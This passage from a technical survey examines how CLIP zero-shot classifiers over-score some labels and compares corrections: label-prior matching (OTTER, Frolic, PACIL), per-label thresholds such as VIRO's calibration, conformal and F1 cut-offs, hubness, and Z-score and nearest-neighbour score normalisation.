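| SUN397 (scenes) | 47.1% | 6.7% | 54.1% |

The collapse on the last two datasets comes from the search for the weights. Shin and colleagues tuned prior matching's settings on 10 labelled images per class and found that this fails when the test classes are unbalanced. Since the equation has only one solution, an accurate solver would not end up at 9.5%. The comparison therefore shows that OTTER is easier to run, because it has no settings to tune, but it is weaker evidence about which constraint is better.

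OTTER received the true label totals in these tests. On an unbalanced dataset, part of its gain comes from knowing which labels are common, which would help even a classifier with no per-label offsets. Balanced datasets give cleaner evidence that CLIP has these offsets. On Pets, which is balanced, CLIP predicted some cat breeds too often and others too rarely, and OTTER gained 5 points. Shin and colleagues attribute the bias to label frequency in the pretraining data, but they didn't count the labels there.

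**When the totals are wrong.** Shin and colleagues bound the damage. Let $\pi^*$ be the assignment under the right totals and scores, $\hat\pi$ the assignment under the wrong ones, $\Delta_\nu$ the error in the label totals and $\Delta_C$ the error in the costs. Then

$$\|\pi^*-\hat\pi\|^2\;\le\;\kappa^2\left(\|\Delta_\nu\|^2+\|[\Delta_C]_+\|^2+r^2\right)-\|w^*-\hat w\|^2$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ keeps only the positive errors, $r$ measures how far the wrong solution is from optimal, and $w^*$ and $\hat w$ are the solutions of the corresponding dual problems. The constant $\kappa$ depends only on the original problem. The bound says that small errors in the totals can't change the assignment without limit, but nobody has worked out $\kappa$ for a real dataset, so it gives no figure for lost accuracy.

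With two labels, if a user claims 60% dogs when the truth is 50%, OTTER moves a tenth of the images from "cat" to "dog", so accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. With many labels, the loss can be larger because one misplaced image can displace another from its label, which can then displace a third.

In a simulation with two overlapping groups of points, OTTER with slightly wrong totals still beat the uncorrected classifier when the label shares had changed a lot since training. Shin and colleagues also estimated the totals from 10 labelled examples per class. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, these estimates gave 55.8% accuracy, compared with 81.4% with the true totals and 48.4% without correction. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was only 1.8 points lower with the estimates than with the true totals.

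### Using CLIP's own guesses as labels

The stationary-distribution method finds the prior by solving $q=Pq$, where $P$ holds CLIP's average softmax probabilities for the images of each true label. Frolic, the method in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting*, replaces the true labels with CLIP's predicted labels. It groups the images by predicted label, computes $P$, solves for $q$ and subtracts $\log q_l$ from the score of each label $l$. The corrected scores give new predictions, and the process repeats until $q$ barely changes. On ImageNet this took about 10 rounds, and accuracy stopped improving after six.

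When CLIP's guesses are wrong, the estimated offset can be too small to correct the bias. In the four-photograph example, CLIP calls A, B and C dogs. Its average share for "cat" on those three is 18.3%, and its share for "dog" on D, the only predicted cat, is 20%. The estimated offset is $\log(0.20/0.183)=0.09$, far too small to change the guess for C, so the loop stops. With the true labels, the offset would be 1.28, enough to correct C.

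Frolic does better on real datasets, where most guesses are right. These are accuracies with only the bias correction applied, for two sizes of CLIP model:

| Test data | Smaller model: before | Smaller model: after | Larger model: before | Larger model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 datasets | 65.1% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 68.7% | 69.7% | 75.9% | 76.2% |
| Average of five ImageNet variants | 58.5% | 61.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% |

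The full method adds a second classifier, which models each label's images as a normal distribution around the label's text embedding. With the smaller model, the full method averaged 70.9% accuracy across 11 datasets, compared with 65.4% for CLIP alone. Replacing the bias correction with simple averaging of predictions gave 69.3%. Using true labels instead of guessed ones gave 71.9%, about one point higher than the full method. The full method took 6.5 minutes on ImageNet, compared with 6 for CLIP alone.

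Frolic can estimate $q$ without knowing how common each label is in the user's images, but classification still requires these label shares because the corrected scores lack a term for them. Frolic omits this term on the grounds that test benchmarks are generally balanced.

### Correcting as images arrive

Some applications, such as a robot's camera, have to label each image at once. Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, keep CLIP's past softmax outputs but not the images, and re-estimate one weight per label after each new image. The estimate uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

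1. Multiply each stored output by the current label weights and rescale it to add up to 1.
2. Average the results to get new weights, and blend them with a fixed starting guess.

The data's share of the blend grows in proportion to $t/N$, where $t$ is the number of images so far and $N$ is the total number in the stream. The user must therefore know $N$ in advance.

Han and colleagues then divide each label's probability by its estimated weight. This is odd, because they define the weights as estimates of how common each label is in the stream and assume that CLIP's pretraining labels are equally common. Under those assumptions, Bayes' rule requires multiplying by the weights, since a more common label should get a higher probability. Dividing makes sense only if the stream is roughly balanced, so that a large weight indicates bias.

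On 13 datasets, the correction raised average accuracy from 55.6% to 58.2% with a small CLIP model and from 66.0% to 67.3% with a larger one. On ImageNet it added between 2.1 and 2.6 points for each of five models. OnZeta, an earlier online method, came within 0.6 points of it on ImageNet but gained only about 0.3 points on the 13 datasets. Han and colleagues shuffled every stream at random and averaged five runs. But a real camera would show long runs of the same few objects, and dividing by the weights would penalise the labels that are present.

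### Bias or a real majority?

Suppose CLIP labels 90 of 100 photographs "dog" and 10 "cat". The folder may really hold 90 dogs and 10 cats, in which case CLIP is right every time. Or it may hold 50 of each, with CLIP over-scoring "dog" so much that it gets 40 of the cats wrong. The predicted shares are the same, but the right responses are opposite:

| What the folder holds | Accuracy if the user leaves the scores alone | Accuracy if the user forces a 50:50 split |
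|---|---|---|
| 90 dogs, 10 cats | 100% | 60% |
| 50 dogs, 50 cats | 60% | up to 100% |

The predicted shares can't separate CLIP's bias toward a label from the label's real share, because the average prediction reflects both. If CLIP's score for label $l$ contains a bias $o_l$, and the label's real share is $\pi_l$, the best classifier uses $\alpha\, s(x,l) - o_l + \log \pi_l$, so the bias and the share both enter as one number per label. Prior matching and OTTER avoid the problem by having the user supply $\pi_l$, while Frolic and the online method treat the labels as balanced.

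The photographs themselves hold more information than the predicted shares. If a folder is half cats, its images should fall into two groups of similar size, whatever CLIP's scores for the names. Tang and colleagues use this in PACIL, a method for training a classifier that learns new classes in stages. Each stage brings the names of the new classes and a set of unlabelled images. PACIL decides whether to trust the skew in CLIP's predictions as follows:

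1. Average CLIP's softmax shares over the images. Call the result $\bar p$.
2. Make a second version of the predictions by prior matching to equal shares $u$. PACIL does this with Sinkhorn iterations, which adjust one label's offset after another until all the totals match, and need no tuning.
3. Start from the balanced version and let the images revise it. A clustering method finds the centre of each label's images and moves each image towards the labels whose centres are closest. Call the new average shares $\bar q$.
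4. Compute how much of the original skew has come back:

$$\rho=\frac{(\bar q-u)\cdot(\bar p-u)}{\|\bar p-u\|^2}$$

If $\rho$ is above one half, $\bar q$ is closer to CLIP's original shares than to equal ones, and PACIL keeps the original predictions. Otherwise it uses the balanced predictions. In the dog example, $\bar p$ is 90% dogs. If clustering from a balanced start gives 80% dogs, $\rho = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ and PACIL treats the dog majority as real. If it gives 55%, $\rho = 0.05/0.4 = 0.125$ and PACIL treats the skew as bias.

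Tang and colleagues compared this rule with always keeping CLIP's original shares and with always balancing them. On aircraft models, where the classes are balanced, the rule matched always balancing and was 5.26 points more accurate than always keeping the original shares. On SUN scenes, where the classes differ in size, it matched always keeping them and was 4.07 points more accurate than always balancing. On UCF, a set of human actions, it switched between the two from stage to stage and beat the better fixed choice by 0.18 points. These accuracies are averages over the stages for the classifier that PACIL trains on the predictions, so they measure the effect on zero-shot CLIP only indirectly.

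The test covers three datasets. The rule applies one treatment to all of a collection's labels, even when the collection has both a real majority and a biased name, which call for different offsets. The rule also depends on images of the same label lying close together. PACIL's weakest results came on ObjectNet, which is designed to vary the objects' rotation, background and viewpoint. Still, the choice of prior seems to matter more than the clustering method. When Tang and colleagues gave the selected predictions to MOON, a rival clustering method, its average gap to PACIL shrank from 2.94 points to 0.73.

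### Small batches and missing labels

Label shares that are correct in the long run can still be wrong for a small batch. If a user draws 100 images at random from a collection with 10 equally common labels, each label will appear about 10 times, give or take 3. Forcing exactly 10 of each would make even a perfect classifier mislabel about 12% of the images. With 10,000 images and exactly 1,000 of each label, the figure drops to about 1.2%.

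The problem is much worse when most of the listed labels are absent. *Behavioral Affinity Transduction for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Classification* (2026) studies batches of 75 images scored against a dataset's full list of class names. If that list has 1,000 names, at least 925 match no image. Prior matching to equal shares would raise the scores of these absent labels until they held at least 92.5% of the total probability.

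Methods that infer from the batch which labels are in use have the opposite weakness. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision–Language Models* (2026) warns that unconstrained adaptation may drift when few labels are present, while references fixed to the label names may be too conservative. EM-Dirichlet, which assumes that a batch contains few of the listed classes, gave PACIL worse training labels than CLIP's uncorrected predictions did, because the batches in that test contained all of them.

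Wrongly assuming that classes are equally common does less harm when a method relies on the assumption only weakly. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses unlabelled sound clips to refine the centre of each class, which implicitly treats the classes as about equally common. It beat zero-shot classification by 4.9 points on balanced batches and by 3.1 points when the most common class had 20 times as many clips as the rarest.

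Images that show none of the listed labels cause a different error. Softmax shares add up to 1 for every image, so a photograph of a horse in the dog-and-cat folder still counts towards the dogs or the cats and distorts the offsets. Tang and colleagues tested this by mixing in images from earlier stages, whose labels were not among the current candidates. PACIL's average accuracy fell by less than a point on each of two groups of three datasets when these made up 20% of the images, and by 3.3 and 3.6 points when they made up 50%. A photograph of a person beside a car also breaks the assumption that each image has exactly one correct label, because both labels are right but their shares cannot both be 1.

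## Setting a separate threshold for each label

With a separate threshold for each label, a classifier doesn't have to assume that every image has exactly one correct label. VIRO computes such a threshold for any label, even one with no collected images. Park and colleagues found that these thresholds were 2.3 points more accurate than one fixed threshold in a test on sentences about people, although a stricter fixed threshold might have done as well.

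### How VIRO checks a detected object

VIRO takes a sentence such as "the blue cup on the wooden table" and either draws a box around that object or reports that the image doesn't contain it. A language model first turns the sentence into a short program, with steps such as finding all the cups and keeping the blue ones. To find the cups, VIRO runs Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any noun phrase and returns boxes. Such detectors often return confident boxes for objects that aren't there. Park and colleagues set the detector's threshold low so that it misses few real objects, and use CLIP to remove false boxes.

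For a crop $I$ and a label $l$, the verification score is the label's average two-way softmax share against $K$ common categories, called anchors:

$$S(l\mid I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s(I,l)/\tau}}{e^{s(I,l)/\tau}+e^{s(I,c_k)/\tau}}$$

where $c_k$ is an anchor and the temperature $\tau$ does the job of $1/\alpha$ in CLIP's softmax. Each term depends only on the gap between the label's similarity and the anchor's, and it equals one half when the two are the same. VIRO keeps the box if $S(l\mid I)\ge\delta_l$, where $\delta_l$ is the label's threshold.

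Comparing a label with anchors doesn't remove its offset. In this invented example, the anchors are "dog", "car" and "chair", and $\tau$ is 0.01:

| What the crop shows | Label tested | Label's similarity | "dog" | "car" | "chair" | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person | person | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.999 |
| a coat on a chair | person | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| a spinning wheel | spinning wheel | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

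The coat gets a higher score as a person than the real spinning wheel gets as a spinning wheel, so any single threshold for both labels that keeps the correct "spinning wheel" label also keeps the false "person" label.

The temperature affects how precisely the threshold must be set. At $\tau=0.01$, most terms are close to 0 or 1, so $S$ is roughly the share of anchors that the label beats. At $\tau=1$, $S$ is almost exactly one half plus a quarter of the average gap, and the three scores in the table become 0.518, 0.503 and 0.501. Park and colleagues don't state the temperature, but the boxes in two of their example pictures show numbers from 0.500 to 0.502. If these are verification scores, the temperature is probably much closer to 1 than to 0.01, and a fixed threshold must be accurate to about the third decimal place.

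### How VIRO chooses the threshold

The calibration has three steps:

1. Take five images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and use Grounding DINO to crop each one to the object that the class names. This gives 5,000 crops.
2. Compute the verification score of label $l$ for every crop, whatever the crop shows.
3. Set $\delta_l$ so that it selects the top $k$% of these scores, where $k$ is typically 10.

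The last step seems to mean that $\delta_l$ is the 500th highest score. The cropping matters because people appear in many photographs of other things. If 1,000 of the 5,000 images showed a recognisable person, the 500 highest scores for "person" would all come from those images, and the threshold would reject the other 500.

VIRO needs to embed the crops only once. A new label then requires one text embedding and 5,000 dot products, which take negligible time compared with the 0.71 seconds VIRO needs to run a program on an image.

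Park and colleagues describe the threshold as the level that CLIP consistently reaches when it confidently recognises the label. For most labels it is something else, because almost none of the 5,000 crops show the label. Let $f$ be the share of crops that do, $t$ the share of those that pass the threshold, and $a$ the share of all other crops that pass. Since 10% of the crops pass in total,

$$f\,t+(1-f)\,a=0.10$$

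If one ImageNet class matches the label, $f$ is 0.001 and $a$ must lie between 9.9% and 10.0%, however well CLIP recognises the object. The calibration therefore determines the false-acceptance rate on unrelated objects, but not the share of true matches that pass.

Broad labels are different because they match many ImageNet classes. About 118 of the classes are dog breeds and about 59 are birds. The table gives the rates implied by the calibration's numbers if CLIP ranks every true match above every other crop. Park and colleagues don't report these rates.

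| Label | Matching classes | Matching crops | Other crops that pass | Matching crops that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe | 0 | 0 | 10.0% | none to measure |
| toaster | 1 | 5 | 9.9% | 100% |
| bird | 59 | 295 | 4.4% | 100% |
| dog | 118 | 590 | 0% | 85% |

For "dog", the threshold falls among the scores of real dogs, so VIRO rejects 15% of them even though CLIP makes no mistakes. A broad label gets a stricter threshold than a narrow one, whether or not the broad label's scores are too high. Broad labels tend to be common words, so the calibration would raise the thresholds of many common labels even if CLIP had no frequency bias.

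"Person" is hard to place in the table. Only three ImageNet classes name people (ballplayer, groom and scuba diver), but a crop of a jersey or violin often includes the person wearing or playing it. If 400 crops showed a recognisable person, only 100 of the other 4,600 could pass, a false-acceptance rate of 2.2%.

Leaving the matching crops out of the calibration would fix this. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which lists every breed under "dog", so a program could exclude the matching crops for many labels.

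### What an equal false-acceptance rate achieves

Setting each label's threshold at the 90th percentile of its scores on other objects fully corrects a per-label offset. If the similarity of "person" were 0.03 higher on every crop, its verification scores would rise on both the reference crops and the user's crops, so the threshold would rise too and the same boxes would pass.

Some labels remain easier to find than others even when each has its own threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that a program thresholds the raw similarity, and that a label's scores on other objects average 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold that passes 10% of other objects is 0.166. That threshold passes 99% of true matches for a label whose matches average 0.21 with the same spread, but only 59% for a label whose matches average 0.17.

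The share of accepted boxes that are correct also depends on the share that were correct before filtering. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false-acceptance rate of 10%, 90% of the accepted boxes are correct if half of the detector's boxes are correct, but only 33% if one in 20 is. An ideal contrastive model would also need a different cut-off for each label, but that cut-off depends mainly on how common the label is in the user's images, which VIRO's calibration does not take into account.

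The 10% false-acceptance rate applies to random ImageNet objects, whereas Grounding DINO's false boxes contain objects that resemble the label. VIRO also tests the noun in the sentence, so "guy", "woman" and "kid" each get their own threshold. A false box for "woman" will often contain a man, and almost none of the calibration crops show men. The actual rate is therefore probably well above 10%.

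Yang and Hostens (2026), in *OpenVeil*, avoided this problem by collecting the detector's false boxes. Their tool hides people in videos from calf barns before release. As in VIRO, Grounding DINO proposes boxes and another model checks each crop, but here that model is a classifier for the single label "person". They trained it on 50,756 of the detector's proposals, of which only 1,444 showed people. On test videos, the classifier's scores ranked a person above a false box 99.4% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the detector's own scores. Collecting false boxes in a similar way for each of VIRO's labels would give thresholds that suit the errors VIRO has to catch, but it would require running the detector on the reference images again for every new label.

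### Fixed against per-label thresholds

Park and colleagues tested VIRO on two kinds of sentence. Some describe a person who is in the image, and the true positive rate is the share of these for which VIRO draws the right box. Others describe something that the image doesn't contain, and the true negative rate is the share of these for which VIRO draws no box. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above it:

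| System | True negative rate | True positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 22.8% | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| + program of steps | 38.9% | 74.6% | 56.8% |
| + checks on spatial relations | 39.3% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| + CLIP check, fixed threshold | 43.1% | 74.4% | 58.8% |
| + CLIP check, per-label thresholds | 50.2% | 71.9% | 61.1% |

The per-label thresholds raised the true negative rate by 7.1 points and lowered the true positive rate by 2.5 points. A stricter fixed threshold would also have raised the first rate and lowered the second. Park and colleagues report only one fixed threshold and don't give its value, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from treating labels differently and how much came from being stricter.

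The paper tests several values of $k$, the percentage of crops that each threshold lets through. As $k$ grew, balanced accuracy stayed stable and the true positive rate rose slightly. If balanced accuracy stayed at 61.1% up to a true positive rate of 74.4%, which is the rate with the fixed threshold, the true negative rate there would be 47.8%, compared with 43.1% for the fixed threshold. That would be a real advantage for per-label thresholds, but the test is limited evidence for it because the slight rise may not reach 74.4%.

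A bigger problem is that the test sentences mostly refer to people, so most of the labels are words like "man" and "woman", which probably have similar offsets. One threshold chosen for people might work nearly as well as a separate threshold for each word. If CLIP does overrate people, calibration should make VIRO stricter about them. The result fits this explanation, but it also fits any other reason for a stricter threshold. If CLIP has a frequency bias, calibration should also help VIRO accept rare objects more often, but the ablation can't test this. For sentences about objects other than people, Park and colleagues report results only for the full system, which has a true negative rate of 52.9% and a true positive rate of 60.8%. They don't break down any results by label frequency.

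Much of VIRO's lead over rival systems comes from its ability to answer that nothing matches. NAVER, which also reasons in steps, normally retries when it finds no match, and its balanced accuracy on the sentences about people was 33.8%. When Park and colleagues turned off the retries, NAVER's balanced accuracy rose to 63.2%, above VIRO's 61.1%. NAVER then found fewer of the people who were present (54.8%) but rejected more of the sentences that matched nothing (71.6%).

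The calibration could provide a much more direct test of frequency bias than the ablation does. It measures how high each label scores on thousands of objects that it doesn't describe, which the studies of CLIP's accuracy don't measure. Park and colleagues don't list their thresholds, but anyone could compute thresholds for a thousand labels, leaving out the matching crops, and check whether they rise with the number of pretraining captions that mention the label.

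### Thresholds from true matches

A user who has images that match the label can instead control the share of true matches that pass. Setting the threshold at the 10th percentile of those images' scores keeps 90% of them. The false-acceptance rate then varies from label to label, as the true positive rate does under VIRO's rule.

The difficulty is that true matches are scarce. Suppose a label has five, like most labels in VIRO's calibration set, and the user sets the threshold at the lowest of their five scores. On average, 83% of new true matches will pass. But if the user repeated this with a fresh set of five images, the actual rate would range from about 55% to 99% in nine out of ten cases. The false-acceptance rate is much easier to measure. With 5,000 independent crops, the standard error of a 10% rate is

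$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{5000}}\approx 0.4\ \text{percentage points}$$

The five crops of a class resemble one another, so the real figure is somewhat larger. If all five always passed or failed together, it would be 0.9 points.

Yang and Hostens saw this instability with far more than five examples. When they split the test videos into two halves with 86 people each, the best threshold was 0.12 on one half and 0.56 on the other. The tool still hid 170 of the 172 people when they applied each half's threshold to the other half. Their classifier separates people from calves so well that few crops score between the two thresholds. CLIP's scores overlap more, so a similar gap between thresholds would probably cause more errors.

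Small changes in the target can also matter a great deal. Yang and Hostens tried setting the threshold so that the tool kept 99% or 98% of 481 people in the training data:

| Share of training people kept | Threshold | Test people hidden | Frames with a false box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.067 | 172 of 172 | 24.9% |
| 98% | 0.091 | 172 of 172 | 5.6% |

One per cent of 481 people is about five, and keeping or missing those five changes the number of false boxes more than fourfold. Requiring the tool to keep every person in the training set pushed the threshold to the bottom of the scale, because one or two difficult or mislabelled people then determined it.

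**Conformal prediction** corrects for small samples. It sorts the calibration scores and sets the threshold at a position chosen so that a new score falls on the correct side with at least a stated probability. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it in *What Remains OOD?* to limit false acceptances. With $n$ background images and a permitted error rate $\alpha_{\text{err}}$, their threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha_{\text{err}})\rceil$-th lowest score. If $n$ is too small for that score to exist, the threshold is infinite and the program accepts nothing.

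If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The chance that the score exceeds the threshold is therefore at most $\alpha_{\text{err}}$, whatever the distribution of scores.

The class-conditional version applies such a rule to each label's true matches separately. Each label's threshold is the score at position $\lfloor \alpha_{\text{err}}(n+1)\rfloor$ from the bottom, and a new true match passes with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{err}}$. Separate thresholds matter because a pooled threshold can meet its target overall while failing some labels. If a collection has five people for every spinning wheel, a threshold that keeps 98% of the people and 50% of the spinning wheels keeps 90% overall.

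For a target of 90%, the rule gives the following results. The last column is the range that contains the actual true positive rate in nine out of ten calibrations.

| True matches of the label | Threshold | Actual true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none, so the program accepts everything | 100% |
| 9 | lowest score | 72% to 99% |
| 20 | second-lowest score | 78% to 98% |
| 100 | 10th-lowest score | 85% to 94% |
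| 1,000 | 100th-lowest score | 88% to 92% |

The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can miss the target. With five true matches, the rule can guarantee 90% only by accepting every image, so it is useless with VIRO's five images per class. About 100 true matches per label would be a reasonable minimum, or 100,000 images for 1,000 labels.

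Conformal prediction also requires the calibration images and the user's images to come from the same source. The offset of a label such as "horse" changes between photographs and sketches, so a threshold fitted on photographs would have no guarantee on sketches.

### The cut-off with the best F1 score

Another common choice is the threshold that gives the highest F1 score on labelled images. If $\mathrm{TP}$ is the number of correctly accepted images, $A$ the number accepted and $P$ the number that really show the label, then

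$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{A+P}$$

Accepting one more image with probability $p$ of showing the label adds $2p$ to the numerator of $F_1$ on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises $F_1$ only if $2p > F_1$. The best cut-off is therefore the score at which the probability equals half of the best achievable $F_1$. For a label that CLIP recognises well, with a best $F_1$ of 0.9, the program should accept images that are at least 45% likely to show the label. For a difficult label with a best $F_1$ of 0.3, the cut-off falls to 15%. The rule accepts more doubtful images for the labels that CLIP recognises worst, which some users won't want.

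The F1 cut-off also depends on how common the label is in the labelled images. If the label is much rarer in the user's collection, an image with a given score is less likely to be a true match there, and the cut-off is too low.

When a label has few true matches, a small change in one image's score can cause a large change in the threshold that maximizes F1. Suppose five images that match a label score 0.25, 0.24, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17, and the only other images above 0.17 score 0.21, 0.19 and 0.18. The best threshold is 0.20, which accepts four true matches and one false one, for an F1 of 0.80. If the fourth match had scored 0.185 instead of 0.20, the best threshold would be 0.17, with an F1 of 0.77. A change of 0.015 in one score therefore moves the threshold by 0.03, which is as large as many of the offsets it is supposed to correct.

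### Thresholds do not carry over between models

Published thresholds may not transfer to another model, since the DataComp cut-offs showed that even a global threshold depends on the model. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) used a threshold on the similarity score to estimate whether an object is present, to help CLIP handle captions such as "a kitchen with no toaster". They ran a detector on 300,000 web images to label objects as present or absent, fitted a logistic curve to the similarity scores, and set the threshold where presence and absence are equally likely.

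That point was 0.215 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and 0.147 for a model of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B. A user who applied the OpenAI model's threshold to the LAION model would reject many objects that are present.

Pokhrel and colleagues' threshold for OpenAI's model also changed with the sample, from 0.234 with 20,000 images to 0.217 with 150,000 and 0.215 with 300,000. With 20,000 images, chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.017. The researchers note that the small sample was unbalanced, and the point of equal odds depends on the share of positive examples. As with the F1 cut-off, the threshold partly reflects the mix of labels in the calibration data.

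Their results also give some idea of how badly a single threshold works. In the largest sample, a randomly chosen present object had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen absent one about 90% of the time. This comparison pools different labels, so very large differences in offset between labels would have lowered the figure. But the detector determined which objects counted as present or absent, and objects that a detector clearly finds or clearly misses may also be easy for CLIP.

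Luo and colleagues set one threshold per model and use it for all labels. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, measures how often 37 models recognise unusual concepts, such as fictional objects or things seen from odd viewpoints. For each of 2,000 background images, they computed the similarity with all 553 concept phrases and kept the highest. The model's threshold is the 1,901st-lowest of these 2,000 values, so a new background image has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it for even one phrase.

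The thresholds ranged from 0.100 for a SigLIP model to 0.580 for a small model trained on DataComp. Luo and colleagues prove that recalibrating this way makes decisions independent of the scale of a model's scores. If a strictly increasing function transforms all the scores, the threshold changes with them and every decision stays the same. The same calibration rule can therefore be applied to a new model, but the thresholds have to be recomputed.

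Converting thresholds by adding a constant doesn't work either. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Luo and colleagues got thresholds from 0.295 to 0.300, depending on the version. The threshold was 0.287 for a LAION-trained model of the same size, probably the one Pokhrel and colleagues used. The two models' thresholds differ by about 0.01 under this rule and by 0.068 under the other. Apparently the LAION model gives lower scores to typical images but similar scores to the best matches among hundreds of phrases.

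Using one threshold for 553 phrases makes it hard to compare concepts within a model. The highest score for each reference image tends to come from phrases with large positive offsets, so those phrases largely determine the threshold for all the others. On the harder part of the benchmark, the models recognised 68.9% of synthetic and fictional concepts on average but 24.6% of fine-grained objects and textures. Some of that gap could be due to differences in offsets rather than in recognition.

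The way the harder images were selected has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues kept images whose similarity to their own phrase was below 0.303 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. This kept 77% of the images for concepts that change over time and 28% of those for cultural concepts. A category whose phrases have low offsets would contribute more images to the harder set even if CLIP separated them well.

Setting a threshold for each phrase would have taken almost no extra computation, because every similarity between the 2,000 images and the 553 phrases had already been computed. The standard error of a 5% false-acceptance rate would be about 0.5 percentage points per phrase. The choice of reference images would matter more than this sampling error. A quarter of the images are handwritten digits, which probably score low for most phrases. If no digit passed a phrase's threshold, a 5% rate over the whole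 set would mean 6.7% on the other images.

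## Normalising a label's score by its top-k reference scores

Image search engines and speaker-recognition systems, like CLIP classifiers, have some candidates that score high against almost everything. Engineers in those fields correct each candidate's score using the scores it gets on a fixed reference set, much as VIRO uses reference scores to set its top-10% thresholds. Several of their methods are meant to suppress hubs, which are candidates that rank among the top matches for unusually many queries. Hubs can arise even when every label is equally common in the pretraining data.

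### Why hubs form

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset was among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points. They measured the skewness of these counts, which is near 0 when the counts are spread evenly around $k$ and large when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 random points in a cube and $k=5$, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100.

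On average, a point near the centre of the data is closer to the other points than an outlying point is. In 3 dimensions this hardly matters, because most points have some neighbour that is much closer than the centre. In 100 dimensions, the distances between points are almost equal, so being slightly closer on average is enough to make a central point the nearest neighbour of many others.

Cosine similarity compares directions, so it produces hubs only if some directions are more central than others. Radovanović and colleagues saw no hubs when they used cosine similarity on normally distributed points centred on zero. CLIP's image embeddings are not centred on zero, so central labels have an advantage.

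The advantage can be large. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports figures for ImageBind, which embeds images, text and sound in one space. Images have an average similarity of 0.311 with their own captions, while the centre of all the captions has an average similarity of 0.454 with those captions. Moving one image towards that centre raised its average similarity with the captions to 0.392, which was enough to make it a hub.

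A label's embedding can be central because its name is vague or because of how the text network handles the wording. This could explain why the classes that CLIP over-predicts on ImageNet are not generally the common ones. Before CLIP, *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem* (2014) found that hubs lowered accuracy in systems that learned to map one kind of embedding to another. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) reduced hubs and raised accuracy in image labelling by mapping labels into the image space instead of the reverse.

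### Z-scores from speaker verification

A speaker-verification system decides whether a recording comes from the person it is supposed to come from, by comparing a score with a threshold. Some people's voice profiles score high against many strangers. Z-normalisation corrects this by scoring each profile against a cohort of other people's recordings and using the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Applied to CLIP, with a label in place of the voice profile and reference images in place of the cohort, it gives

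$$z(x,l)=\frac{s(x,l)-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the label's scores on the reference images. Accepting a label when $z\ge c$ is the same as giving it the threshold $\mu_l+c\,\sigma_l$.

*A Unified Framework for Score Normalization Techniques* (Mariéthoz and Bengio, 2005) puts this method in one framework with its counterpart, T-normalisation, which uses the scores of one recording against many profiles. For CLIP, T-normalisation would subtract the same number from all of an image's label scores and divide them by another, which helps with thresholds but cannot change which label scores highest.

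*Privacy-Preserving Speaker Recognition with Cohort Score Normalisation* (2019) notes that cohort scores rarely follow a normal distribution, so speaker-verification systems commonly compute the mean and standard deviation from only the highest scores. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), normalising with recordings of people who were not enrolled improved detection by about 4 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate. Using the enrolled speakers as the cohort distorted the statistics when those speakers formed clusters, probably because someone who sounds like several other enrolled speakers gets a high mean and an undeserved penalty.

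The reference images can also be true matches. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024), which uses CLIP to find anomalous images, computes each label's mean and standard deviation from images that show the label. A score of $-2$ then means an image matches the label much worse than a typical true example. A single cut-off on these scores therefore works much like per-label thresholds set from true matches.

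### Corrections that emphasise the highest scores

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the mean of a candidate's $k$ highest reference scores. For a label, this is

$$s'(x,l)=s(x,l)-\lambda\,r_k(l),\qquad r_k(l)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in \text{top }k}s(x_j,l)$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ reference images that score highest for label $l$.

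Researchers had already developed similar corrections for translating words, where a program matches the embedding of an English word with the embeddings of Italian words. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, becomes, for CLIP,

$$\text{CSLS}(x,l)=2\,s(x,l)-r_k(x)-r_k(l)$$

where $r_k(x)$ is the mean of the image's $k$ highest label scores. *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that the term for the query, here $r_k(x)$, is the same for every candidate and so cannot change the winner. Dividing the rest by 2 leaves $s(x,l)-\tfrac12 r_k(l)$, so for choosing a label CSLS is Nearest Neighbor Normalization with $\lambda=\tfrac12$.

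The inverted softmax, from Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, divides by a sum over reference images instead of a sum over labels:

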